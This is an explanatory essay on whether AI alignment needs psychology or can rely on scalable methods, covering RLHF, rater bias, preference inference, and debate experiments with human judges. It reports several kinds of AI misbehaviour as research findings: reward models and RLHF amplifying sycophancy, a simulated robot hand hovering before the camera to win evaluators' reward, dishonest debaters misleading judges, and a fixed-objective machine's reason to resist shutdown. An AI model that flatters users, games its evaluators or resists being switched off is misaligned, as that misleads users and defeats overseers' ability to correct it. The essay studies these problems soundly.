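# Whether aligning AI requires psychology and social science or can rely on scalable methods

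## How human judgement enters AI training, and what the dispute is about

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what people would want on reflection, not merely what they happen to reward. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work on this partly by having people compare a model's answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. The people comparing answers make mistakes, many of them in the same direction. Some researchers hold that alignment therefore requires studying humans, either by modelling how they think or by running experiments on how they judge. Others treat people as a source of labels and rely on methods that improve with more data, computing power and AI assistance.

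The two camps overlap a good deal. Geoffrey Irving helped invent debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Debate is one of the best-known proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Irving later co-wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), the best-known call for social scientists to find out whether such methods work on real people. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, also titled *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), listed debate among the company's lines of research and advertised full-time jobs for social scientists.

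### Why developers ask people instead of writing rules

Nobody knows how to write down what people want in a form a machine could follow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, needs a reward function, a rule that turns the robot's sensor readings into a score. It is unclear what that rule should be for scrambling an egg, and a simple approximation tends to produce a robot that scores well without doing what people wanted.

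Judgements about language and ethics are hard to capture in rules. Irving and Askell point out that values are entangled with facts, so even a clear rule depends on a system recognising the things the rule mentions. A rule about gender, for example, needs a system that can identify gender, but several commercial classifiers misidentified 1% of white men and up to 34% of black women. People also have sound intuitions that they cannot explain, and these intuitions vary between cultures and situations.

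People can often recognise a good result when they see one, so developers ask them to judge specific examples. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. Between half an hour and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the tasks. About an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour the researchers did not know how to write a reward for by hand.

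### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model.

1. Developers start with a model that can only continue text, and train it on something like 10,000 written examples until it answers questions instead of rambling on from them.
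2. People compare pairs of answers to tens of thousands of prompts. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people are likely to prefer.
3. The language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the kind that score well. A penalty holds it close to its starting point, because the score is only a proxy and a model that chases it too hard ends up with answers that score well and are bad.

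The second step needs some link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the choices people made are as probable as possible under the formula. Christiano and colleagues compare the result to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

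The formula RLHF uses to model people's choices has been traced to a choice rule due to Luce and Shepard, both mathematical psychologists. RLHF therefore already contains a very small theory of human judgement: each answer has a hidden worth, and people report it with some noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls the model "deliberately minimal" and treats it as a local approximation to a complex process. Otherwise, RLHF treats the human as a black box, using people's judgements as training data without modelling how people reached them.

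RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows the first, text-predicting stage. According to Lambert, developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and AI now makes some of the judgements that human raters used to make. The leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, so the quality of human judgements matters in practice.

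### When more raters do not help

Suppose answer A is worse than answer B by 0.5 on the scale of the formula. If raters responded to quality alone, they would pick A about 38% of the time, and the reward model would correctly put B ahead. But A has a confident tone, and the tone earns it 1.0 from raters. They now choose as though A led by 0.5:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62

The reward model fits these choices by scoring A half a point above B. It has learned that the worse answer is better.

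Hiring more raters does not improve this. With 100 raters, the share who prefer A will fall within about ten percentage points of 62% nineteen times out of twenty. With 10,000, it will fall within one point, but the developer will still be measuring the wrong quantity.

Random error has a different effect from tone. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. If raters made that error instead of being swayed by tone, they would pick A 39% of the time rather than 38%. Random answering moves the figure towards 50% but never past it, so B stays ahead, and with enough raters the developer will see that. The effect of tone is systematic error, which leans the same way across people or cases, so more data does not average it out. Tone causes a problem because raters share the same leaning. If half of them liked a confident tone and the other half disliked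 it just as much, A would win about 40% of the comparisons and B would still come out ahead. Taking a majority vote does not help either because, as Irving and Askell note, voting turns weakly good judgements into strong ones and weakly bad judgements into worse ones.

Training then enlarges the error, turning a modest preference among raters into an answer the model gives nearly always. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard idealised result for the last step of RLHF, in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(βr). Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards higher reward. Suppose the model originally wrote A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 0.5. After training, it writes A 62% of the time at β = 1, 88% at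 β = 4, and more than 99% at β = 10.

The numbers in the example are invented, but there is decent evidence that tone affects raters' judgements. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid the instruction from the raters. One group of raters marked errors and another scored overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the truth. Raters missed factual errors generally, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound more assured. The researchers also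 found signs that RLHF makes models more assertive, but they call this evidence preliminary, and the models they compared differed in other ways.

There is evidence of another bias in the reward models themselves: sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers, added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's reply, and generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored these answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeable answers scored higher on average. When they drew several answers to each of these prompts and kept the top-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number drawn. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure reduced it. Optimisation seems to magnify whatever preference the reward model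 has, good or bad. Their mathematical analysis assumes unlimited comparison data, so the bias cannot be due to a shortage of raters.

The obvious fix is to subtract the bonus for tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists "confidence bias" among the common faults of preference data, separately from label noise, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels. Both work when there is a fact to check. When there isn't, the developer has to know that the 1.0 bonus is a mistake. The comparisons can't show this, because raters would also split 62 to 38 if A really were better by 0.5 and tone had no effect. Length raises the same problem. People tend to prefer longer answers, sometimes because the answers are padded and sometimes because the question needed a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that two methods of removing the preference for length made reward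 models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where the longer answer was useful to raters.

Both sides can draw on these results. Shapira and colleagues interpret their own results as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, which need not inherit the raters' biases. They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may share the misconception. This is a hypothesis about people, which researchers can test by varying who does the labelling.

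### Three things "alignment needs psychology" can mean

People who say that alignment needs psychology or social science may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The modelling claim is that an AI system must contain a model of human cognition, because otherwise it cannot tell which of a person's actions reflect what they want and which are mistakes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for a version of this in *Human Compatible* (2019). Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that the two cannot be separated by observing behaviour without an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

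The testing claim is about methods of oversight, regardless of what the AI system contains. If a method relies on human judges, whether it works depends partly on how they behave, which has to be tested by experiment. Irving and Askell add that most machine learning researchers lack the background to run these experiments well. This does not commit them to the modelling claim, because they think debate could work even with a judge who leans on heuristics, intuition and emotion and has no consistent set of values for a model to capture.

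The hiring claim concerns how many social scientists alignment needs. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take thousands to tens of thousands of people, in millions to tens of millions of short interactions, and they concluded that a project of that size would need many social science researchers. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, says that cognitive science has so far had little part in shaping the leading systems, and aims to mobilise the field. The hiring claim needs more premises than the testing claim, because a few well-designed experiments might settle what matters, or a handful of psychologists might train everyone else. It does not follow from the modelling claim either, because a system could learn its model of human cognition from data without any psychologists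 on staff.

The opposing view is that general methods are enough. Its background argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers made early progress by building in their own understanding of the problem, but general methods of search and learning that could use ever more computing power later did better. Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think" fails over time, even though it helps at first.

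It is unclear how far Sutton's argument applies to alignment. If it does, methods that use more computation will overtake hand-built theories of human bias, as they overtook hand-built chess knowledge. But the rules of chess settle who has won, so more computation yields more wins. In the tone example, more computation yields answers that please raters more, which are not necessarily better answers. Sutton's argument is about how to pursue a target, and here the target, rater approval, is itself flawed.

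Those who favour general methods usually reply with some form of scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define this as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The term also covers the methods proposed for it, such as debate, which let a weaker supervisor, often with AI help, judge a stronger system's work. Related approaches let an AI system do the rating, or train a strong model on a weaker one's labels in the hope that it will outperform the weaker model. Humans have a smaller role in some later versions. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, defines the term as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, without mentioning people.

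Sutton's lesson counts most against the modelling claim, at least when researchers write the model by hand. It counts much less against the testing claim, which many people who work on scalable oversight accept in practice. Bowman and colleagues, for example, tested their experimental design on human participants, who answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than the assistant did alone, and better than they did without it.

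## Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

The best-known version of the modelling claim is in Russell's *Human Compatible*, which proposes three principles for AI. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains why the uncertainty matters. A capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to stop people from interfering with it, but one that is unsure what people want has some reason to let them switch it off, since they may know something it doesn't.

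Behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want because they often act against their own interests. *Human Compatible* says in a later chapter that machines must understand enough of human cognition to infer what people want despite their mistakes.

Russell has in mind inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Economists have long done something similar, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Both fields assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs, apart from some randomness, which is probably close enough to the truth for driving routes.

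Assuming that people act rationally can lead a system to misjudge what they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A system that assumes rationality might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. In fact, the student has fallen for the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. If the system thinks the student overvalues immediate pleasures, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

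### Four explanations for choosing cake

Could an AI work out a person's biases and wants together, just by watching? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it could not. They split a person into a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases:

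behaviour = p(R)

The AI sees only the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the AI the best possible chance by assuming that it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Take someone who always chooses cake over salad. At least four combinations of wants and planner fit:

| Person | Wants | How they choose | What a helpful AI would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | Cake | Always picks the best option | Cake |
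| Perverse chooser | Salad | Always picks the worst option | Salad |
| Creature of habit | Nothing in particular | Takes cake regardless | Either |
| Weak-willed dieter | Good health | Picks whatever tastes best now | Salad |

Suppose the taste of cake is worth 3 to the dieter and the taste of salad 1, while the health effects are worth −4 and +1. Salad is better overall, by 2 to −1, but a planner that counts only taste picks cake.

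All four people eat cake every time, so watching more lunches won't tell them apart. Hearing one of them say "I wish I ate better" may not either. The dieter would mean it, but the creature of habit may say it out of habit, and the cake lover may enjoy sounding virtuous. A planner can account for speech like any other behaviour.

The general theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, whatever the reward function, meets this condition.

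An AI that acts on the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by regret, the gap between the value a person could have had and the value they get. They use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the worst possible. In the lunch example, let the better dish be worth 1 and the worse dish −1, so serving the wrong one gives a regret of 2. If an AI always serves cake, its regret could be the full 2. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 whichever dish the person wanted. Without further information, it can't guarantee anything better. This result covers only the worst case, so it doesn't tell us how badly an AI would do with a typical person.

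### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple hypotheses, the usual way to rule out silly ones, doesn't rule out the perverse chooser. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and prove two results.

The silly explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. If a planner and reward function fit a person, running one on the other produces the person's behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each silly explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program. The cake lover rewards whatever the person does and picks the highest reward. The perverse chooser is the same with both signs reversed. The creature of habit rewards nothing and repeats the behaviour.

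A reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple. If you reverse both the reward function and the planner in any explanation of behaviour, however sensible, the two changes cancel out. The predictions stay the same, and the program is barely longer.

Both proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short to write. This assumption is needed because someone could rig a language so that the true explanation was a single symbol. Small differences in length also matter. Under the standard way of favouring simplicity, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 20 bits amounts to odds of about a million to one.

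Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation, the one people would endorse, is considerably more complex than the silly ones. They argue for this but don't prove it, and a proof seems hard to give because it would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably solve the original problem. Part of their argument is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the amount people would pay for goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to get the size of such effects right and classify them as mistakes. People's judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures and individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

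The practical conclusion mostly holds even if the conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity pushes the AI towards the wrong answer. If it is false, the sensible explanation is about as simple as the silly ones, so the AI still has little reason to choose it.

### What psychology can supply

The AI lacks a normative assumption, which would tell it what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share some normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

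I think this argument for bringing in psychologists is weaker than it looks, because the results of psychology experiments are also observations of behaviour.

 

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linda problem as an example. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. The data contain only the participants' answers. Researchers can call the common answer a mistake because it breaks a rule of probability, but they have to supply that rule themselves and assume that participants understood the question as intended.

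Hardly anyone disputes the rules of probability, but other standards of rationality are more contested. People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days typically choose the $110, but when the thirtieth day arrives, some of them take the $100 instead. An experiment can show that they switch, but not which choice reflects what they really want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

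Psychologists can find out which normative assumptions people share, how stable these are, and where they break down. Somebody then has to decide whether to build the shared assumptions into a machine, and experimental results alone can't settle that.

RLHF already contains a normative assumption. Its formula for comparisons models people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they want and otherwise err at random. This sensibly rules out the possibility that people consistently choose what they don't want, or choose purely out of habit. But it also implies that a dieter who keeps giving in to cake wants the cake more than to stick to the diet.

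Horter and colleagues try to relax this assumption. Their version of the formula multiplies the difference between two answers' scores by a number representing how rational the rater is. Developers normally use the same number for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate how likely the rater's choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they lower the number when a bias seems likely. Suppose three raters fall for the Linda problem and one doesn't. If each biased choice gets a weight of 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.9, the correct answer wins with a weight of 0.9 against a combined 0.3.

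They tested this on questions designed to elicit biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. On the larger of two datasets, the model answered correctly 42% of the time before training, about 2% after the usual training, and 68% after training with the adjusted weights. The gains depended on whether the language model could identify the bias. Results improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias it identified with more than 85% accuracy, but barely changed for the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy.

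The normative assumption in this experiment came from the datasets, which specify the unbiased answer to each question. A psychologist helped develop the smaller dataset. On the larger one, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the language model when it got the bias's direction backwards. So a modest amount of psychology helped a lot once a general method could apply it at scale, at least for textbook biases with agreed answers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic.

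### Learning how people go wrong

Another approach is to learn the planner from data instead of writing it by hand. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with simulated people moving around a grid in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers trained a neural network to model how these simulated people planned, then used it to infer what the simulated people wanted.

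Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the network needed an extra assumption. In one version, the researchers gave it the simulated people's true wants for some of the tasks. In another, they first trained it to imitate a perfect planner, on the assumption that people are close to rational. An AI acting on the inferred wants obtained 90% of the available reward in the first version and 86% in the second, averaged over all the simulated people. Assuming that people are noisily rational gave 80%, and assuming that they are perfectly rational gave 67%.

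Learning the planner reduced performance, though. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact model of planning recovered 98% of the reward and the neural networks recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that for the foreseeable future AI systems would need a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases. Better networks may since have narrowed this gap, but they would not remove the need for the extra assumption.

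A version with no such assumption was better at predicting the perfectly rational person's moves but far worse at inferring what that person wanted. On new grids, it predicted 72% of the moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. The wants it inferred yielded only 3% of the available reward, compared with 89% for the other version.

Biases can make it easier to infer what people want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, and so reveals nothing about which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an AI that knows about the optimism learns more from this mistake than from the rational person's behaviour. This strengthens the case for modelling people, provided that the model is right.

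*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) deals with a narrower kind of error, in which the person judging an AI is wrong about what it did. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera instead, and evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball rewarded it. With a model of what the evaluators believed, the AI could have attributed the reward to grasping rather than hovering.

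Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and suppose that a person likes or dislikes each feature to some degree:

feedback = sum of (how far the person believes each feature is present × how much they like it)

true value = sum of (how far each feature is actually present × how much they like it)

If the AI knows the evaluator's feedback and beliefs, it can solve the first equation for what the evaluator likes and use the result in the second. This fails if the feedback doesn't fully determine what the evaluator likes. If an evaluator never notices security vulnerabilities in code, their feedback is consistent with liking vulnerabilities. Showing them code in which they do notice one can reveal whether they like vulnerabilities, even if they keep misreading other code.

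Nobody has an exact list of what people believe and which features they care about. Lang and Forré therefore introduce "belief model covering". A substitute model covers the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the true one allows. If the substitute also leaves no ambiguity about the values, the AI can recover the correct ones without knowing the true model. They suggest building the substitute from large pretrained models, where one represents what actually happened and another represents what the evaluator would think happened. The second might be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and the paper is purely theoretical.

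If this approach worked, it would weaken the contrast between modelling people and relying on scale, because the model of the person would come from general training and improve with it. Lang and Forré still make the normative assumption that people can be wrong about the facts but that their feedback otherwise reflects what they like. This accounts for the evaluator whom the robot hand fooled, but not for the dieter, who isn't mistaken about the cake.

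### Better predictions of human choices

General methods have become good at predicting people's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen better than specialised models from cognitive science did in all but one of the experiments compared. On average, it gave the choice a participant actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did well on some kinds of experiment missing from its training data.

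For prediction, this result supports Sutton's view. A general model with a lot of data outperformed models that psychologists built by hand, although psychologists also ran the experiments that produced the data.

But even a perfect Centaur would not be enough to infer what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for an AI that can already predict everything a person will do. Centaur could learn that the person in the example always takes cake, sighs while eating it, and buys a gym membership every January, but each of the four explanations is consistent with all of this behaviour.

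Some cognitive scientists object that Centaur doesn't explain behaviour either. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it specifies no mechanism. They think it could equally well learn patterns that no human mind shows, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that matching people's outputs does not show that a system works the way people do.

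A model of the mechanism might do better, as in a case that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want the money and think her hand is strong enough to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same move. If we could read Alice's decision procedure and see that it estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, we would conclude that she wants money. That only works if we know which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning, and labelling the parts of a human brain in this way is itself a hard problem. Still, the case is a reason to care about how people think as well as what they do, and Centaur's accuracy doesn't address that reason.

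### Experimenting instead of watching

Psychologists also intervene, changing someone's situation to see how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this helps. It considers a user who learns by trial and error which of several options is rewarding, and an AI that sees only the user's choices.

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal half the time, and a diner remembers 40% of the bad meals as good. The diner then remembers 70% of the meals as good (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). If the same distortion applies to every restaurant, the diner behaves exactly like someone with an accurate memory in a town with better restaurants. Biechy and colleagues prove that an AI watching only the diner's choices can do no better than guess which of the two it is observing, however long it watches.

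However, the AI may be able to detect a distortion that depends on what the diner already believes, such as confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against their existing views. It can test for this by arranging a run of bad meals at the diner's favourite restaurant. An unbiased diner eventually goes elsewhere, while a strongly biased one explains the bad meals away and keeps coming back. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the diner is confident enough to begin with, a long enough run distinguishes the two with as little error as desired. The test can fail for distortions that don't depend on belief. It is not known whether the AI could ever detect confirmation bias by watching alone.

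This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose AI already knows how the person would respond to any run of bad meals. The intervention works because Biechy and colleagues have narrowed the possibilities to two kinds of diner, who learn in the same way and differ only in whether they perceive their meals accurately. The experiment can identify which of the two a diner is, but it can't show that returning after ten bad meals is a bias rather than loyalty to the owner.

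## Testing whether people can judge AI arguments

In debate, people judge arguments rather than relying on a machine to work out what they want from their behaviour, so the method depends on whether they can tell which side is right. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell proposed testing this by experiment, without waiting for AI systems that could debate well. Researchers have since run such experiments, first with human debaters and later with AI ones.

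### How debate works

In a debate, two AI systems take turns arguing, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train both systems purely to win, as they would train a system to play Go.

Irving and Askell give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska debater has no answer. The judge can follow this exchange even without having thought about passports before. The exchange is also evidence about objections that never came up. If the Alaska debater is good at predicting which objections will win, and its best one failed, the others would probably have failed too.

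Debate relies on the hypothesis that the most convincing argument will be true and useful. This may hold partly because the judge doesn't have to check a whole argument. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one of them is false. If the honest debater can point to the half containing the false step, and keep halving what remains in the same way, the judge has only one step to check after about 20 rounds.

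Irving and Askell guess that debate amplifies the judge's existing ability. A judge who corrects a bias when someone points it out will do better with debate than without, but one who likes hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and training will make them better at it. Debate may therefore help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it. They call this only an intuition, and they did not know which side of the threshold people are on. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

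### Putting people in the AI's place

AI systems in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. One debater tells the truth and the other lies. The experimenters know the right answer but the judge does not, though the judge needs to be able to check a few facts.

They had already tried this informally. In one game, both debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge could not see. The debaters could mark rectangles on the image and describe what was in them, truthfully or not, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. In one round, the honest debater marked a dog's floppy ear, and the liar called part of it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replied that, if so, the cat's head would be where the photograph showed only brick, and the liar soon gave up.

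The honest player usually won, by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could expose the lie. Irving and Askell gave this result little weight, because a judge could also catch the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. That test works because people find it hard to invent details that fast, which might not be true of an AI.

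They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. In one, the judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert did not know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected the misunderstanding, which would have been easy to fix. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several others who read the finished transcript all identified the honest expert. Two debates are weak evidence, but the failure had more to do with the format than with the judge's ability to reason.

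### How a dishonest debater wins

OpenAI ran further debates between people in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described in *Writeup* (2020). The debates were about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

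Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered attention away from weak points. The researchers then made the debaters choose one claim at a time and argue only about that. But each argument had to fit into 250 characters, and the dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient.

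The researchers' remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions several copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with one another, then shows the judge any contradictions. This is easy with AI systems because developers can copy them, but the researchers could only approximate it with people, for example by using teams of two.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. The honest debater can't narrow the argument down by halves, because they don't know which half contains the error. If one step in 1,000 is false and the judge checks 20 at random, the judge will find it only 2% of the time. An honest argument of the same length would pass those checks too, and a dishonest opponent could insist that it has a flaw somewhere, so the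 judge sees almost the same thing in both cases.

Such arguments are not hard to make. The debater picks a claim that would support the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, argues for it, and repeats this until they have a stock of plausible false claims to build on. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. Earlier mathematical results in favour of debate had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw.

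Even a judge with no biases would face this problem, so it does not come from human psychology, unlike the misunderstanding in the computer science debate. Experiments with people revealed it, but a solution probably has to come from the rules of debate rather than from better judges.

### Debate against a single adviser

Later experiments used AI debaters and mostly compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both found that debate did better. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the work of Michael and colleagues and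 two 2022 papers by Parrish and colleagues that debate helps only when the debaters know more than the judge.

Judges often have opinions already. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These participants judged specific claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could question it over three rounds.

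| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Debate's advantage was large for the mainstream group but only about five percentage points, and not statistically significant, for the sceptics. Much of the difference came from judges who were right at the start. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who began with the right one, the judge kept it only 49% of the time. Hearing an opposing debater seems to make people less likely to give up a correct answer.

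But consultancy is a weak baseline. Its adviser argues for a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would score 50%. Real AI systems are right far more often than that on many questions. A more useful baseline is a judge who sees the model's own best answer, an arrangement called "open consultancy". Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

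### People helped by a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two such tests. In the first, 192 people each answered four hard questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers chose questions so that the model's answer was right on three out of four, and told participants it was usually but not always right.

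Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. They were right on 72 questions that the model got wrong, but wrong on about 100 that it got right.

In 20 of the 72 cases where participants caught the model's mistakes, the model gave the correct answer this time. In 40 others, participants noticed it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to several questions, or both. A model that was consistently wrong, or that lied competently, would give participants fewer contradictions to notice.

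Half of the participants also read arguments for both answers before chatting, a simple form of debate. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong.

The second study gave people more time and access to the internet. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. They saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of AI-generated questions to investigate. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help, so the study doesn't show whether better questions would improve people's judgments.

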